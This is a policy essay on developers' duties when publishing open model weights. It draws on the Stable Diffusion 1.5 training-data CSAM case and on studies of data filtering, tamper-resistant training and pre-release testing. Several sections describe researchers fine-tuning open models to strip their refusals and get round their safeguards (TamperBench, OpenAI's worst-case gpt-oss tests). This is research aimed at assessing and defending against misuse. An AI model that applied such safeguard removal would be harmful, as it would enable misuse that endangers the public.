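This argument holds for private copies but not for new downloads from the developer. A developer that keeps its download page open is still supplying the model, millions of times a month in the case of gpt-oss-120b. If it learns of a serious danger or completes a worthwhile patch, it can change what new users download, even if others keep using older copies. Even after losing control of the weights, a developer can limit the consequences by warning hosts, helping platforms identify modified copies and publishing filters for businesses.

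The developer's duty therefore shrinks after release to match what it can still do. Once it has closed the download page, notified its known users and offered to help hosts, there may be little more it can reasonably do. Hosting platforms and cloud companies then have more control than the developer, so by the same reasoning each should be responsible for the copies it stores or runs.

A harder objection is that a developer could reduce its future duties by deliberately giving up control. A company that hosted the invented model would have to count £300,000 of preventable harm a month, while one that published the weights would count only £49,500, even though the public faced the same danger. A test that began only after release would reward a company for making its model impossible to fix. The developer had full control when it decided to publish, so it should count the loss of later safeguards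 against publishing.

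## The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion is a family of AI models that turn a written description into a picture. The New York company Runway published the weights of version 1.5 on Hugging Face in 2022. In December 2023 a researcher reported that the model's training dataset contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Runway removed the model eight months later, but many people already had copies, and a copy was back on Hugging Face by 7 September 2024.

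### The model and its training data

Stability AI, the London startup that develops Stable Diffusion, says it didn't release version 1.5. Soon after Runway published the model, Stability asked Hugging Face to remove it as a leak of intellectual property, then dropped the request. Before Stability dropped it, Hugging Face flagged the page as disputed and reserved the right to disable it, according to *Legal issue(s)*, a notice by julien-c. Hugging Face was therefore prepared to disable the page over a commercial dispute well before anyone asked it to do so for children's safety.

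The model's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a list of links and captions for about 5.85 billion pictures on the public web. The list doesn't contain the pictures themselves, so anyone who trains a model on it has to download them from the original websites. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, tried to exclude illegal material with keywords and a classifier that scored how likely each picture was to be sexually explicit. On releasing the list, LAION warned that the data was uncurated and that even the filtered part might include harmful content. It also advised against using the data in commercial products.

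LAION knew that its filters might miss abuse images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* found that its leaders had discussed the possibility in public chats as early as 2021.

### How Stanford identified the images

David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began investigating the dataset in September 2023. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, he said that someone outside Stanford had noticed suspicious content in it but couldn't get anyone to act.

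Searching for such images is illegal for most people, so Thiel's team used methods that didn't require looking at any. They started with the entries most likely to be illegal and sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches. The team then looked for entries similar to the confirmed ones and ran those through PhotoDNA too. A classifier from the child-safety non-profit Thorn helped them find images that weren't yet in any database. Finally, they compared the dataset with a list of exact fingerprints from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

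Thiel (2023) published the results on 20 December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Press reports gave different totals because they counted different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3,226 | Images that Thiel's methods flagged as suspected CSAM |
| 1,008 | Flagged images that outside experts confirmed |
| 2,236 | Links that LAION later removed because they matched lists of known or suspected CSAM |

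The other 2,218 flagged images may also have included abuse material. C3P could check only some of them, and about 30% of all the links the team tried were already dead. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

LAION (2024) reached its own figure of 2,236 links by comparing the dataset with about 16 million fingerprints from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets abuse images removed from the internet, and with a further list from Thiel. The three lists produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches, which add up to 2,861, so some links must have been on more than one list. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. But the real total could be higher, because the comparison covers only images those organisations already knew about, and an exact fingerprint no longer matches if anyone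 has altered the file. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* gives another figure, 1,673, without explaining it.

### Illegal training images and the ability to make new ones

Abuse images in training data harm the children they show because every download copies a record of their abuse. Anyone who downloaded all the images in LAION-5B would almost certainly have possessed illegal ones, whether or not they trained a model.

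A model's ability to produce new abuse images is a different harm, with a partly different cause. Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from explicit pictures of adults and ordinary photographs of children, and it can combine the two. Thiel concluded that the abuse images in the dataset probably influenced the model's output, but not necessarily by much. The 1,008 confirmed images were about one in 5.8 million entries. He was more worried about repeated copies of the same picture, because they could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

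Newly generated images also hurt real children. In December 2023 Thiel told Hendrix of at least five incidents in the previous couple of months in which people had made explicit pictures of schoolchildren, apparently with models derived from Stable Diffusion.

Even removing the illegal links before training therefore wouldn't have made the model safe. The developers would also have had to leave out either most of the explicit pictures of adults or the pictures of children.

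### What cleaning the dataset achieved

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published, and urged people to delete or clean their copies. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The criticism is fair, because an earlier private warning would have let LAION act sooner. But someone had tried to report the problem before Thiel began investigating, apparently without success.

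Cleaning an open dataset was harder than Thiel had first expected. If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of those links. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries, which hid the illegal links among harmless ones. People with old copies could then delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

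LAION published the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 in two versions. The stricter one also leaves out most sexually explicit pictures, about 176 million entries, or 3% of the original. A model trained on it should be less able to combine sexual content with images of children, so this version reduces both kinds of harm.

None of this changed models that developers had already trained. Deleting a link to a picture doesn't remove what a model has already learned from that picture. Thiel told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models". When LAION published the cleaned dataset, he praised it but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

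### Runway's removal and the copies that remained

Runway had deleted the model from Hugging Face the day before, on 29 August. It called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained" and didn't mention child abuse. ABC News reports that David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still available. Runway may already have been planning the removal, but it came 253 days after Thiel's report.

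The removal inconvenienced people only briefly. When a user, aki0327, asked on Hugging Face's forum why the page no longer worked, someone replied with directions to a copy with the same content. Hugging Face's download count for that copy was 3.77 million in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. Because the count fell, it can't be a running total, and the platform's counters normally cover about a month. Even allowing for repeated automated downloads, the copy was one of the easiest places to get the withdrawn model. Another copy, labeled as a mirror of the deprecated original, was still on the platform in August 2026 (Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*).

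Other people had also built models from version 1.5. Thiel thought there were probably thousands, many of them on the image-model site Civitai and many designed to make explicit pictures. These models have their own weights, so Runway's decision didn't affect them.

Thiel had called on legitimate platforms to stop offering versions of the model, particularly those without safeguards. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) asked the companies to respond for *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. Hugging Face said it regularly worked with regulators and child-safety groups to remove abusive material, Civitai didn't reply, and Stability said it hosted only filtered versions. Nine days after publishing his report, Thiel knew of no platform that had removed a model because of it. Hugging Face left Runway's page up until Runway deleted it, and has hosted copies of the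 model since.

Platforms such as Hugging Face could easily have blocked identical copies of Runway's files by recording the files' fingerprints and checking new uploads against them. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested in 2023 that platforms could fingerprint harmful models as they do abuse images, but said that nobody was doing so. An uploader could evade this check by converting the file to another format or training the model a little further, but many people who re-upload a popular model do neither.

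### What offenders have used since

Thorn's case study for the Partnership on AI (2024), published in November, calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "uniquely high risk". It found that versions of the model further trained on explicit pictures of adults were still the most popular way to generate CSAM in dark-web communities devoted to abuse. Some of the evidence may date from before Stable Diffusion 1.5 was withdrawn in August, but the withdrawal could hardly have affected offenders who already had these models.

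Since then, offenders have also turned to newer models. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The totals imply that still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. The foundation warns that the figures depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Its analysts link the rise in videos to several open-source video models released in 2025, although they don't record which tool made each file.

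Offenders also share small add-on files that adapt a general model to produce particular content. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum, some of which reproduced the likeness of known victims (*Harm without limits*, 2026). These files are easy to pass on and work without an internet connection, so removing them from one site achieves little. But an add-on needs a general model to work, which is another reason to care about who supplies that model.

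The figures don't separate the tools, so nobody can tell how much of the 2025 material came from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its share has probably fallen, since it makes still images and offenders increasingly want video. If so, the withdrawal would have had the most effect if it had happened in 2023, when fewer alternatives existed.

### UK law on models made for abuse

AI-generated CSAM was already illegal in the UK, but a model made to produce it wasn't. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates an offence of making or adapting a "thing" for creating such images, or possessing, supplying or offering to supply one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service and electronic information, so it covers a file of weights. Part 5 of the Act creates similar offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

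None of these offences had come into force by August 2026. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, and DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only certain provisions took effect in June. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence in England and Wales will come into force only on a date set by the government.

The offence would cover the models on that dark-web forum but probably not an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which its developers made as a general image generator. In its May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models to create CSAM. The EU's ban from December 2026 also covers some providers whose systems lack adequate safeguards.

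A platform that stores an illegal model for a user doesn't commit the offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A clear report would normally give the platform that knowledge, so charities such as the IWF have considerable power to get these models removed. But the rule also gives platforms little reason to look for such models themselves. Parliament could have limited this protection to platforms that take reasonable steps to check, for example by comparing uploads with fingerprints of known illegal models.

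The Act also addresses the risk that developers might commit a crime if they test whether a model can produce CSAM and it does. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved organisations run such tests, and DIGIT reports that these "authorised testers" would include child-safety charities and technology firms. Under the Act, ministers can permit organisations to possess an illegal generator for purposes such as testing. The IWF welcomes this but points out that companies still have no legal duty to test their models before release or to share the results.

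### What was reasonably practicable, and when

No AI-specific law required Runway to withdraw the model in 2023 or 2024, so the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard applies only by analogy. By that standard, the most effective time to act was before the model's release in 2022.

Thiel believes that if LAION had consulted a child-safety organisation, it could have removed every known abuse image while compiling the dataset. The model's developers could also have filtered the images using the explicit-content scores that LAION supplied with the links. LAION later found that nearly all the matches had very high scores, so a simple cut-off would have excluded them along with most of the adult pornography. This might have made the model worse at drawing people, but it is hard to call the loss of a few per cent of the training data grossly disproportionate.

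The risk was also foreseeable. Google trained its Imagen model on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to release it, after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the data. A developer could therefore have found a serious problem by checking the data before publishing a model.

By 2023 nobody could withdraw the copies people had downloaded. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of C3P told O'Brien and Hadero. But Runway could still have stopped supplying new copies. It had reason to consider this well before December, because *Generative ML and CSAM*, which Stanford Internet Observatory wrote with Thorn earlier that year, had reported that people were using open image models to make abuse material.

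After Thiel's report, the case for removing Stable Diffusion 1.5 was very strong. Deleting a page takes minutes, and lawful users could have moved to newer versions with better filtering. Runway might reasonably have taken a few days to read the report and warn users. But LAION withdrew its dataset within a day, and Runway's reference to unmaintained code was not a good explanation for a delay of eight months.

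Researchers had the best reason to want continued access. Even Thiel said some people still needed to study how the training data had affected the model. Runway could have restricted the page to verified researchers, much as LAION now asks people to state their affiliation before downloading the cleaned dataset.

By August 2024 the removal could achieve much less, but it was still worth doing because its downsides were small. Hugging Face could also have deleted the copies that other people had uploaded, and a search of its own site would have found the most popular one. Removing that copy would have made the model harder to find for casual users and for people building new "undressing" apps. The model's easy return is weak evidence that withdrawal doesn't work, because Hugging Face never tried to keep the model off its site.

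Thiel could investigate LAION-5B because it was public, and he suspects that other image generators have similar problems to varying degrees. Blame should therefore not fall only on the organisations whose data outsiders could inspect. He also noticed that later versions of Stable Diffusion were safer in some ways but came with less information about their training. If only developers who publish their datasets face criticism, more developers will keep theirs secret. Developers should have to check their training data for abuse images whether or not they publish it.

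## What must be done before weights are released

The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 could have filtered its training images in 2022, but by 2024 nobody could do that for the copies people had downloaded. A company that hosts a model can launch it with a weak safeguard and replace it later, but a company that publishes the weights has to do nearly all its safety work first. It also has to assess what people could do with the model for as long as they use it, not just how it behaves at launch.

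### Counting the whole period of use

Several things change after release. People move to newer models, so an old one gradually does less harm. But those who keep using it get better search tools, cheaper computing and better ways of training it further, so each misuser can do more with the same weights. Defences elsewhere, such as software patches, may also improve. If these changes continue at steady rates, the total harm is roughly

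*H* = *h* / (*a* + *e* − *g*),

where *h* is the monthly harm at release and *a* is the monthly rate at which people abandon the model. Outside defences reduce the harm at the rate *e*, and better tools increase it at the rate *g*. The formula works only if *a* + *e* is greater than *g*. Otherwise the monthly harm never shrinks, and the total keeps growing for as long as people use their copies.

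Suppose, with invented figures, that a model does £100,000 of harm a month at release and that its use then falls by 5% a month. A safeguard that the developer can add only before release would cost £3 million and halve the harm. By analogy with the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, and with a disproportion factor of 2, the developer should add the safeguard unless it costs more than twice the harm it would prevent. Because the safeguard halves the harm, this limit equals *H*, the total harm the model would do without it.

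| Assumption | Total harm | Is the safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and defences stay as they were at release | £2 million | No |
| Tools add 3% a month | £5 million | Yes |
| Tools add 3% and defences remove 2% | £2.5 million | No |

A developer that considered only the tools available at launch would wrongly leave out the safeguard if tools later improved and defences didn't. HSE asks duty-holders to consider only reasonably foreseeable hazards. Developers can't foresee every future tool, but they can foresee that people will remove a model's refusals and connect it to a search engine, because people have done both to earlier models.

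### Whether outside defences and open research change the answer

In the last row of the table, improving defences make the safeguard unnecessary even though misusers' tools get better too. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint industry letter from July, argues that open models help defences improve faster because defenders can use them to study attacks and many teams can find and fix weaknesses.

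This is a good argument about software, because if an open model can find a flaw in a program, the program's owner can use the same model to find and patch it. But the patch helps only those who install it, and many Windows owners were slow to patch the BlueKeep flaw.

The argument is much weaker for biology. In his reply to the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. A developer should therefore estimate *e* separately for each danger, and count only defences that exist or that someone is building.

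Openness also helps safety research. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. But what researchers learn from a published model mostly protects later models, because nobody can add new safeguards to copies already in use.

Much of this research doesn't need the most dangerous models either. O'Brien and colleagues published their experimental models for other researchers to study, and those models are less capable than other open models of similar size. For work that needs a more capable model, Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes, in which researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. The value of research is a good reason to publish models that would do little harm in the worst case, but developers still need to assess the worst case first.

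### What data filtering can achieve

The most promising lasting safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, often only hides it.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on all the data, and others on a version without material related to biological weapons. To filter the data, a program first searched each document for listed terms, such as the names of pathogens. More than 90% of documents passed this step. The researchers could then discard the rest or send them to a small classifier to recover the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

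The researchers accepted losing some harmless text to avoid missing dangerous text, and discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but no worse on other subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge back. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what protections added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid the rival protection the researchers tested. Many businesses fine-tune open models for innocent reasons and could weaken a safeguard this way without noticing.

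O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and not trained to hold conversations, and that their test used multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology as a substitute for truly dangerous knowledge. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a document, and none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with such documents. They also tried teaching models false biology, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subjects.

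They also ask whether 10,000 steps of retraining is enough. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. Good training data may be harder to get, since other researchers spent more than $200,000 making the biology dataset and its tests. But that obstacle could disappear if someone published a suitable dataset, and the developer couldn't protect an open model already released by improving the filter.

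OpenAI had a weaker result with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that the company reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data hadn't been halved. After they trained both models in the same way to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

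This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Halving the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from, and gpt-oss-120b is far larger than the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. OpenAI also compared two different models, while O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differed only in their data. Casper and colleagues conclude that the filtering details probably matter, but developers often don't publish them.

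O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on technical knowledge because a model can learn precise facts only from the few documents that contain them. A model can be rude, or willing to help a criminal, without knowing such facts. Filtering is therefore most useful against dangers that depend on rare expertise. If the computing to train a model cost £100 million, filtering at under 1% of that cost would add less than £1 million. A developer could hardly call that grossly disproportionate if the model might otherwise help someone make a biological weapon, though the developer should also count any useful knowledge the model loses.

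### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also train a model so that its refusals are harder to remove. This would be very useful if it worked reliably, because it wouldn't require new pre-training.

A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security group, tested 21 open-weight language models in this way. The researchers could alter every one to get round its safeguards, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said current defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model will stay safe.

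*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counted an alteration as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, since a model that loses its abilities along with its refusals is less dangerous. Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had specially trained to resist attack, and those failed too. Ordinary training after the main run seemed to make one family of models harder to alter and another easier, so a developer can't assume that it helps.

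The main tests covered models with up to 8 billion weights, although the team also tried some with 32 and 70 billion, so "leading" overstates what was tested. The researchers studied refusals rather than missing knowledge, so their results aren't evidence against data filtering.

Casper and colleagues found that people who propose these defences often report that they withstand thousands of training examples or more, but that other researchers usually undo them within several hundred steps. A developer should therefore ask outsiders to attack the defence before release, and assume that it will do little against a determined misuser. It may still be worth adding because it could keep ordinary users from weakening the model's refusals by accident.

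Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the Waterloo researchers, still considers open models essential for research and accountability. Her team could run its tests only because the weights were public.

### Testing the model after altering it

If people can alter a published model, its behaviour as released is a poor guide to the risk. Before releasing the weights, the developer should itself make a dangerous version of the model, keep it secure and test it.

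OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two main questions that the company examined before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The first was whether attackers could train the model to reach the "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

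Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff and at least $1 million of computing, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. The biology version scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. Cybersecurity training made little difference, and without hints, no version could complete a simulated attack on a network.

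OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that the model hadn't reached High. These results are much better evidence than a list of requests that the released model refuses. But the researchers admit that they might have missed the model's full potential, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools.

The tests also measure what people could do in 2025. Much of the biology version's improvement came from its use of a web browser, and browsing tools have kept improving. In cybersecurity, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level challenges. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford that many attempts, even though the weights haven't changed.

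A developer should therefore leave a margin for later improvements in tools. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous at 70 points on some test, better tools add about 5 points a year, and people are likely to use the model for four years. The altered model should then score below 50 at release. These numbers are invented, and nobody can predict the yearly gain precisely, but a developer that leaves no margin assumes the gain will be zero.

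OpenAI's second question, about other open models, is harder to justify. Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier releases to the harm the model would add, because the company couldn't intervene after release. A model does add little risk if equally capable ones are already available. But under ALARP, what misusers could get from a competitor counts for little, and if every developer reasoned this way, the risk could grow without anyone being responsible. If each of ten releases were 5% more capable than the best open model before it, the last would be about 63% more capable than the best open model before the first. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and say that developers should consider the absolute risk too.

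OpenAI's reassuring result may not hold for newer models. In July 2025 the company began treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that lag held for biology, open models would have reached the same level between January and July 2026. Yet in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing a deliberately altered version before release.

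### Hosted access first, weights later

Tests can't reveal everything people will do with a model. A developer can learn more by hosting the model for several months before deciding whether to publish the weights. During that time, it can still fix or withdraw the model.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can learn | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private testing | The developer and outside auditors | What an altered version can do | If it comes too close to a dangerous level |
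| Hosted access | The public, through the developer's servers | How people use and misuse it | If filters are holding back serious misuse |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers, with the weights still on the servers | How further training affects the safeguards | If customers easily weaken them, even by accident |
| Publication | Anyone | How widely copies spread | Too late |

During hosted access, the developer should look closely at the requests its filters block. These are a better guide to what people will try after release than a low rate of successful misuse, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters. Some misusers will be missing from these records, though, because they will avoid a service that keeps them and wait for the weights.

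Hosted fine-tuning comes closest to open release. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using it as a trial would usually leave customers' training data unrestricted, to see more realistic misuse. That makes the trial more informative but riskier, so the developer should monitor it closely and start with vetted customers.

Özcan and colleagues also suggest giving the weights of some advanced models only to verified researchers. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, so a developer should do this only if it could accept the weights becoming public. Technical compromises between releasing weights and hosting a model aren't ready to replace hosting. For example, a developer can keep part of a model on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

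Waiting has a cost. Let *q* be the chance that the model has a serious danger nobody has noticed, *v* the chance that hosted access would reveal it, and *H* the harm it would do over the model's life if published. By analogy with ALARP, the developer should host the model first unless

*C* > *D* × *q* × *v* × *H*,

where *C* is the cost of the delay and *D* the disproportion factor. Suppose *q* is 10%, *v* is 40% and *H* is £50 million. The expected benefit is £2 million, so with a factor of 2 the developer should accept a delay costing up to £4 million. If hosted access were unlikely to reveal the danger, a long delay would be much harder to justify.

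The developer should write down its reasons for stopping before the first stage begins. By the time the results arrive, it may have announced a release date, and a competitor may have published a similar model. It should state the score that would rule out publication, how much work outsiders should need to remove the safeguards, and who can block the release. In 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its open model, citing safety concerns. Özcan and colleagues thought the delay might set an important precedent, but noted that OpenAI had based the decision on its own framework, with no outside oversight.

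If a model fails, the developer can keep it hosted, retrain it on filtered data or publish a less capable one.

### Positions on open release in 2026

The main participants in the 2026 debate disagreed mostly about whether governments should require tests before a model's weights are released. Few publicly supported a complete ban on open weights.

The industry letter appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir (Lichtenberg, 2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both sell mostly closed models. The letter soon had more than 70 signatories, and the copy Microsoft published in August has more than 200.

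The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They support rigorous testing but oppose premature restrictions and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This approach suits open weights badly, because by the time someone has demonstrated a harm, the developer can no longer prevent it on existing copies. With a hosted model, the company can wait for evidence of harm and then fix the problem.

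Anthropic replied on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei described models without dangerous capabilities as a public good and agreed that open weights increase competition. But he wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for biological, cyber and alignment risks before release. Smaller models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He added that the tests would work only if they were global, which would require China's agreement.

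Amodei's proposal fits the design-stage argument better than the letter does, because it puts the test at the last point where the result can still change what the developer publishes. His company's commercial interest is still a reason for caution. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models. The report could be true without contradicting Anthropic's statement, which was about a ban on all open models.

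The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had already rated the available safeguards in its 2025 paper *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which names training data curation and full-access audits as two of the most important. An auditor with full access can alter the model and test the result, not only send it questions. The institute calls its ratings best guesses, and it helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so it isn't a neutral judge of data filtering. But the Waterloo results support its low opinion of current tamper-resistant training. The institute also lists keeping the weights of high-risk systems closed as a strong defence.

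In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for review. On 4 August, officials told leading AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

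For safety, exempting open-weight models makes less sense than exempting hosted ones, because companies can repair or withdraw a hosted model if a review misses something, but they can't do that with downloaded weights. Without the exemption, a voluntary American programme might still have attracted few Chinese developers, but it could have set an example for American companies that publish weights.

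In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still hadn't published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. Officials had also considered banning particular Chinese models.

Congress may take a different view. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found it unclear what Congress would do about AI, and thought the states might act sooner. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance was already lobbying to protect open models, partly because they lower the cost of AI. Lawmakers could preserve most of that benefit by requiring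 tests only for the most capable models, as Amodei suggests.
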